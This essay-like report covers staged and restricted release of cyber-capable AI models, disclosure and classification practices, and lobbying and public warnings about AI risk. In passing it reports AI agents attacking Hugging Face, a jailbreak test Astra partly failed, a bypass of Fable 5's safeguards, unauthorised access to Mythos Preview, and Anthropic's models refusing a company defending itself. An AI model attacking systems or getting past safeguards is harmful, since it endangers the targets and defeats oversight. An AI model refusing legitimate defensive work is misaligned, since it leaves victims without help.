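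In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI recommended staged release for future models too, because the delay had given people time to study the risks.

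The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and the second explanation now looks more likely. The copy from Brown is more informative, because two people with a modest budget made OpenAI's restriction on the full model irrelevant after about six months.

### Mythos Preview for defenders

OpenAI switched to a controlled interface for GPT-3 in 2020. Customers sent text to the model over the internet and received its replies, while the weights stayed on the company's computers. With this kind of interface, a developer can filter requests, keep records and shut out people who misuse the model, none of which is possible after publishing the weights.

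In April 2026 Anthropic used such an interface to keep a whole model from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

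Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could repair programs that huge numbers of people use. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

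Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It was therefore trying to give defenders a head start, whereas OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 mainly to learn how people might misuse it.

In October Anthropic moved these partners into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the lowest level covers defensive work. An individual researcher can apply for it with a government identity document and should get an answer in two days. The middle level is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. It allows up to 75 users and requires background checks. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and the US government helps review each application.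 Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a user break its rules.

These checks exist because an attacker and a defender may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, the attacker to break in and the defender to learn how urgently it needs repair. A filter often cannot distinguish between them, so Anthropic judges the person as well as the request.

That works only if the right people are using the accounts. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its plan. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which also relied on Bloomberg's account. The group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It reportedly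 did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

### Telling the people who can repair a flaw

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but the flaws the model had found still needed to be repaired. Anthropic handled them through coordinated disclosure, a standard practice in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details.

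Anthropic described some flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the details. It is practically impossible to work out the original text from a well-made hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. This lets Anthropic keep a flaw secret for now and prove later that it knew about it in April.

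Maintainers now receive reports faster than they can deal with them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI has had similar trouble in its work on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and many volunteers maintain. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 858 findings in 41 projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches that maintainers have accepted, or about one accepted patch for every six findings.

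Some of the other findings may be false alarms, but OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that in a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. If OpenAI's findings are nearly as reliable, hundreds of real flaws are still unrepaired, and an attacker with a comparable model could find them too. A repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to locate the flaw and then target people who have not updated.

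### Astra for the public, with less for most users

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

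Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI planned to release Astra widely and restrict only its most advanced cyber functions. Most users would have the same powerful model, trained to refuse dangerous requests. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still complied with the rest, OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring.

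OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the full cyber functions of its Astra model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group included the US government, companies that OpenAI had already vetted and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue, the defensive level of its access scheme. In November it released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few customers in Daybreak Red, the level for authorised attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* said all approved Red customers would get it within weeks.

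These limits can also block defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused. Forlini reported that it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. A company under attack doesn't have time to apply for access, so developers would do better to approve likely victims in advance.

### Who gains from selection, and who checks it?

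A software company approved to use a restricted model can find security flaws in its products before outsiders do, and an approved security firm can sell a service that its competitors cannot match. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). AI companies can gain as well, because restricting a model can make access to it more valuable, and OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask whether a company is keeping a restriction for safety or for profit, though the danger may still be real.

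OpenAI has offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. This should help defenders who could not have paid, though OpenAI still chooses which of them to admit.

The US government has been the strongest outside check on these decisions. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model that Anthropic had just released to the public. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said this method had exposed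 only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. By August the company was again widening access to Mythos 5. The order showed that the government could overrule a developer within hours, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was right.

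The government, which was one of Astra's first testers and helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access, also has its own interests. An agency that spies on foreign computers may prefer some flaws to remain unfixed. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects. If that body also chose who could use restricted models, it could publish its criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants, but it would need enough technical staff to avoid relying on the developers' judgement.

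### Reporting to officials in confidence

A developer can also tell the government privately about a dangerous result. Unlike ordinary customers, officials can then delay a release or warn other companies. From 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that companies had to tell the government about their training plans and safeguards and share the results of tests for serious risks. However, the order never specified which tests to run or which abilities to report, so a company that tested less carefully would have had less to disclose.

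Hastings-Woodhouse proposes tighter rules for a hypothetical government-run AI project. Its technical teams would report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount and whenever it showed an ability on an agreed list. Urgent reports would go through a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

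A fast channel to officials would be useful if a model behaved dangerously during training, before anyone had planned to release it. The officials would need to understand the report and have the power to intervene.

### Classification and the mistakes it can hide

Governments can go further and classify a finding, so that only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it, and anyone who leaks it may go to prison. American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, although the law treats nuclear weapons design more strictly. A company's discovery about its own model therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous, though a report on the same model by government testers could be classified.

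Classification lets trusted experts study details that nobody should publish. But it also shuts out most of the people who might notice an error, and it tempts officials to hide embarrassing facts. In 1948 an American military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government, but the Air Force refused to produce its accident report, saying this would endanger military secrets. The Supreme Court supported the refusal in 1953. The report, which became available decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

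An agency could hide a failed AI safety test in the same way. It might have good reason to keep the method secret but none to hide the failure, so officials should classify the two separately.

### One finding for three readers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of separation to risk models. A risk model divides a possible disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into steps and estimates how likely each one is and how much an AI system would help. The paper reports support at a workshop of 22 experts for tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail about the same finding. Developers would share the main insights widely but reserve detailed scenarios and sensitive estimates for trusted technical bodies. What each body received would depend on its legal role and security clearance.

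Small changes in the estimates can reverse a risk model's conclusion, so if the estimates are kept secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the conclusion depends on one weak guess. Jackson and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators, and say that no organisation should both audit a developer and provide services to it. Some participants also wanted legal protection for people who report a danger before anyone has fixed it, and a neutral body to collect reports. They pointed to NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, which exists because companies hesitated to share such information with their regulator.

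An invented example shows how the tiers could work. A developer wants to know whether its new model would help untrained people make a biological weapon. It asks 80 volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Five of the 40 people without the model succeed (12.5%), compared with 14 of the 40 with it (35%). With groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

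| Reader | What the developer tells them | What it leaves out | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Both success rates and the uncertainty, the use of a harmless task, the new safeguards, who checked the result and the fact that some details are missing | The task, the volunteers' questions and the model's answers | Press for a delay, and compare the result with later claims of safety |
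| A regulator | Everything in the public version, the design of the trial, the general type of skill, results with the safeguards on and the planned release date | The model's answers and any working instructions | Order more tests, delay the release or question other developers |
| A cleared laboratory | The exact task, the full records and supervised access to the model without its safeguards | The volunteers' identities and unrelated business secrets | Repeat the trial and look for mistakes in its design or scoring |

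If the cleared laboratory discovers that three of the 14 successful volunteers had completed only part of the task, the success rate with the model falls to 27.5%, and the plausible range for the increase includes zero. The developer should correct the public version as well as the confidential ones, or people will go on debating a result that experts with clearance know to be doubtful. The laboratory could also find that the harmless task was harder than the real one, which would mean the trial underestimated the danger.

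Even the public version is an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker could learn from it that the model might help. Publishing it after the safeguards are working reduces that risk. Leaving out the success rates would reduce it a little more, but readers would have to trust the developer about how large the danger was.

### How long a restriction can last

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without filters, identity checks or records, and the developer cannot take it back. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Competitors can also imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training their own model on many of its answers. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more distillation attempts, according to CNA.

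Others may develop the same capabilities independently. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The companies used different tests, so the models may not be exactly equal, but at least one rival seems to have caught up quickly.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this complaint. Once an open-weight model can do a task well, a company that refuses to do it for defenders inconveniences them without stopping many attackers. Developers should therefore keep testing open-weight models and loosen their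 own restrictions when those models catch up.

A delay of a few months can be very useful if defenders use it to remove the danger. After maintainers repair a software flaw and users install the update, the details no longer help anyone attack those users. There is no equally quick fix for biological threats. A new vaccine may take years to develop, and then it has to be made and given to millions of people. Restrictions on dangerous biological details may therefore need to last much longer than a developer's lead over its rivals.

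## What does persuading officials and experts directly achieve?

Restricted access shares dangerous details with people who can use them well. Selective engagement does the same with arguments, which advocates present to the few people who could act on them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has briefed several hundred lawmakers. The heads of AI companies have spoken to senators, the UN Security Council and the president of the United States.

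The results are easy to overstate because a meeting, a signature and a law can all be counted as successes. A meeting gives an advocate access. An official who then signs a statement or makes a speech has given support, which may carry some political risk but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Only binding action, such as a law, an order or a treaty, forces a developer to behave differently.

### Why start with a few people?

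Very few people decide how fast frontier developers work or which rules they must follow, so a small team can meet many of these people within a year or two and have a proper conversation with each. Karnofsky feared that people who hear a brief warning remember that AI will be powerful but forget that it may be uncontrollable. In a meeting, the speaker can notice and correct this mistake.

Privacy also helps, because a minister can admit to knowing nothing about AI, and an executive can say that a product worries them, without a reporter or an opponent publicizing it. AI researchers probably care more about their colleagues' respect than about public opinion, so an argument that convinces their peers may influence them more than a newspaper campaign would.

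Many officials have never heard the case. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes British parliamentarians with two to five staff who must cover everything from local buses to new legislation. When she briefed them for ControlAI, they were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. She also quotes an American advocate who met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that had not realised existing whistleblower laws left out AI developers. Publishing a paper does little to inform such people unless somebody brings it to them.

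Lisa Thiergart made a more technical version of this case when she dissented from MIRI's turn to the public. In a note that MIRI published with its new strategy, she argued that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies lacked strong technical evidence, and that providing it mattered more than making philosophical arguments to the public. She thought MIRI could help, for example, by working out which measurements a regulator should rely on. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

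Almost three years later, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, so her caution about regulation looks justified. Her hopes for the companies look partly justified too, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators. But Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for wanting to slow down, so technical argument was at most part of the cause.

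### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI chose a blunter message and a less technical audience. In late 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians it had never met, offering each a briefing and asking them to sign a short statement. The statement says that leading scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Several MPs and their staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

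ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed in support of its campaign. A year later, 125 had signed after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting signed. About three staff members did this work.

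These figures come from sources sympathetic to ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They declared this conflict of interest. Outsiders can check who has publicly supported the statement, but the success rate depends on ControlAI's own records. The rate also covers only people who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

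Meetings cannot explain all 125 signatures. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings led to a signature, that makes about 78. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began, and they may account for much of the difference.

García Martínez, who had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, found the earliest supporters the hardest to win. Between about 10 supporters and 40 or 50, the number rose steadily as she held more briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Politicians' reactions depended more on a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems than on whether they were Conservative or Labour, which she had not expected. The rise in the success rate from a third to almost half fits her account, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The rise may also reflect rapid changes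 in AI and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, a harm MPs could already see.

Signing commits a politician to less than ControlAI wants. Politicians who sign call for regulation that the government had already promised, whereas ControlAI wants a ban, and the sentence about extinction only reports other people's views. Supporters may also have other aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign with ControlAI, told Fortune (2026) that Britain was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and needed to put research at the top of its agenda. She was not asking for superintelligence, but her remarks are close to the competitive reaction that Karnofsky feared from officials.

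Some supporters did much more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

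In September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

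More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and it also rejected the kill switch. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which was due on 13 November.

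Most of ControlAI's supporters were not in a position to change government policy. About 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and the campaign had concentrated on backbenchers, who do not set policy.

### Congress and the Security Council

American politicians had shown interest earlier, in 2023, when the US Senate held bipartisan AI Insight Forums where experts spoke directly to senators and their staff. MIRI's chief executive attended one and was heartened to see them taking notes on the chance of a catastrophe. He would not have predicted such interest at the start of that year. Three years later Congress was still only considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes risk management and outside evaluation.

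ControlAI has since taken its method to America, where the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) puts the total at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, across all the countries where ControlAI works.

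In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The bills would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders plans to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

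It is unclear how much ControlAI contributed. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, writes that the group had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. But that draft would leave AI development other than superintelligence alone, while the Sanders bill would pause much of it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the American and British bills with growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The summer's cyberattacks had given politicians plenty of reason for that fear, even without a briefing from ControlAI.

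Company leaders Altman and Amodei briefed an even more powerful audience that month, the UN Security Council, as the Associated Press reported. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and President Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

### What the White House accord yielded

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hardly anyone has better access to power than these signatories, so the accord is a good test of what access can achieve.

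The accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems.
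- An independent external auditor to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

These steps are all voluntary, and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn them into law "over time". President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and many developers already had internal safety teams.

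On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders can now see whether a company is late, but missing a deadline breaks no law.

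The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. California partly addressed this in October with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. State legislators, who had far less contact with the companies' leaders than the president did, produced the binding rules.

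Amodei's September plan went further than the accord, which provides for an auditor and regular meetings to set standards. Crowell & Moring's summary of the accord mentions no limit on pace. The president accepted only steps that companies could take without the government's power. Even the meetings may be legally risky, because plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to slow AI down. A law could protect the companies from such suits, but a voluntary accord cannot.

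The accord was a test of the companies' access to officials, and some of the companies may not have wanted a stronger one. An adviser with no product to sell might have pressed for more, but would have been less likely to get a meeting. The table compares the accord with the other efforts.

| Effort | Access | Stated support | Binding action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI in Britain | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 signatories, and more than 70 lawmakers behind a ban | No ban, and the government opposes one |
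| Senate forums, 2023 | Experts spoke to senators and their staff | Serious interest in the risk of catastrophe | No comprehensive federal law |
| ControlAI in the US | 18 members of Congress and more than 90 offices | Two bills to ban superintelligence, though ControlAI's part in them is unclear | None; both bills went to committee |
| White House accord | Six company leaders met the president | A one-page promise, later with deadlines | None |

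### Companies have more access

Anyone who relies on private meetings competes with companies that can arrange many more of them. lgonza searched British government records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

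As lgonza acknowledges, the comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI was mainly trying to meet backbenchers. Ministers also have good reasons to talk to the companies they may regulate. But ministers write most legislation, so the companies were speaking to the people who could have adopted ControlAI's bill. Washington has a similar imbalance. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

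### Does access make advocates less candid?

Advocates who depend on access to officials and experts have a reason not to alarm them. In 2023 Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his co-author Gabe complained that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop but publicly supported something milder, because they thought a full halt was infeasible and asking for one would reduce their influence. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain, even if every statement was literally true, because it predictably left listeners with a false belief.

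Their practical argument is stronger than the accusation. People had often told them that they held a minority view within AI safety, and they blamed this on those who agreed with them but did not say so publicly. Each expert who kept quiet made the next one to speak up look more extreme. If well-known funders, researchers and company leaders all stated their real views at once, none of them would look eccentric, and they could work openly towards a common plan.

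One reader objected that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may ask for $15 because it is more likely to succeed, and this misleads nobody unless they hide their preference for $20. Another doubted that most of the silent experts really wanted a halt, and feared that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead people to suspect dishonesty when others honestly disagreed. A third, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement would have made progress by refusing to compromise.

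ControlAI's campaign partly supports the reader who defended second choices. It first asked parliamentarians to sign up to regulation, then argued for a ban as they came to understand the problem. But it spoke frankly about extinction from the start, and more than 100 politicians signed despite the early warnings. At least in Britain, people who softened the word "extinction" to protect their access may have made their message less clear without needing to.

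Testimony can be incomplete even when it is given to very powerful people. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs. When pressed to name his worst fear, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". One of Leahy and Gabe's readers called this a lie of omission. The senators had just heard the stronger quotation, but Altman's evasive answer made it easier for them to move on.

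PauseAI forbids what it calls "tactical self-censorship". Its *Communication Strategy* says that some organisations hide how worried they are, or avoid asking for the policies they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI says it cannot do the same, because if every group did, nobody would be left to tell the truth. This reason is more modest than Leahy and Gabe's, since it requires only that some groups speak bluntly. MIRI had given a similar reason for its own bluntness.

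A mixture of blunt and moderate groups may therefore do better than either kind alone. When one group demands a worldwide halt, an official may find it easier to accept another group's request for mandatory testing. But moderates can also weaken the blunt groups. "Responsible scaling policies", for example, let companies keep building stronger models as long as they meet set safety conditions. Leahy and Gabe objected that supporters presented these policies as a sensible middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing. In their view, this made a moratorium look extreme and gave companies permission to continue. Moderates can reduce this harm by saying plainly, if it is true, that they would prefer a stronger measure and support the weaker one because it is achievable.

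### Private meetings and public pressure

Public and private persuasion compete for staff and money, and a group that attacks a company in the press may lose its meetings with that company. The British evidence suggests that they also help each other. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only about 5 to 10 signatures directly. But García Martínez found that messages from constituents made the issue more prominent and MPs easier to engage. An MP who received such an email could then ask about it in a private briefing.

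Older campaigns show more clearly what public pressure can add. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. ControlAI had a harder task, because signing a motion commits an MP to little and climate change was already a familiar issue. Friends of the Earth also had at least 120 staff and more than 100 allied organisations. Still, it won a binding law by giving many people a specific thing to ask for.

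Public support without such a request may achieve less. In 2023 Greenpeace activists knocked on 50,000 doors and collected more than 220,000 pledges from voters to consider the climate, but sent election candidates only about 10,000 emails. lgonza concludes that turning broad public support into commitments from particular politicians is difficult, and that ControlAI avoids this by going to the politicians directly. ControlAI then has to find another way to show them that voters care.

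The two approaches also suit different moments. ControlAI had worked with Sobel on emergency powers in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When the attack made AI safety urgent, he already knew the subject and the people who could draft a bill, and he introduced one in September. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin believes such events moved the US Congress more than anything else. He cites the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who warned that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone. He advises advocates to write good legislation before the next shock, while they have time to think.

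Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, and Wiblin doubts a strong bill has that much support. Four in five Americans already want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Advocates can tell members of Congress this in briefings, but most members will also want to know whether the issue will affect how anyone votes in elections.

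## Do public warnings persuade people, and can they backfire?

To worry a member of Congress, a public campaign has to convince voters that AI could be catastrophic, make them care about this more than rents or hospitals, and get some of them to act. Researchers have mostly measured whether warnings change beliefs, because a questionnaire can record a belief a few minutes after a talk, while votes and letters to politicians come months later and have many other causes.

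### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

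*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used anonymous surveys to compare the audience's opinions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

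The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because the median can only move by a whole range. If each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who had known little about the argument moved the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

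| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers' estimates did not have more room to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before and learned nothing new from it. Only two experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group could easily be chance.

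The audience was unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in a 2023 poll. Most people who attend an evening lecture with "Everyone Dies" in the title are already interested in the subject to some degree. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people who would never attend such a lecture would react to the argument.

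Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and the study had no control group. Some people change their answers when they see a question twice, and some feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares could have estimated these effects by giving the same survey before and after a lecture on another topic. They also could not match 40 of the people who answered the first survey to a second one, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the talk's effect.

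Both surveys took place on the same day. An opinion formed in an hour may fade within weeks, especially if nobody else mentions the subject to the person. Only a later survey of the same people could measure how much of the change lasted.

### Short texts and headlines

Few people will ever spend an hour on the subject, so campaigners also want to know whether a few minutes of reading can persuade them. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes to read on average. One described experts' fears, one explained how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of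 federal regulation.

Those percentages are weak evidence. Wilson asked people how the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their opinions before and after, and people often give the answer they think a researcher wants. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and there was no comparison group that read an unrelated text.

Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a statistic called Cohen's f. In Wilson's analysis, however, this statistic measures how much the results differed between the four texts, so it can't show whether reading any of them changed people's minds. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The pilot does suggest that most people who read a short warning will not reject it outright.

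*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is a much larger and better-designed test. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic, and not the style, would differ between groups.

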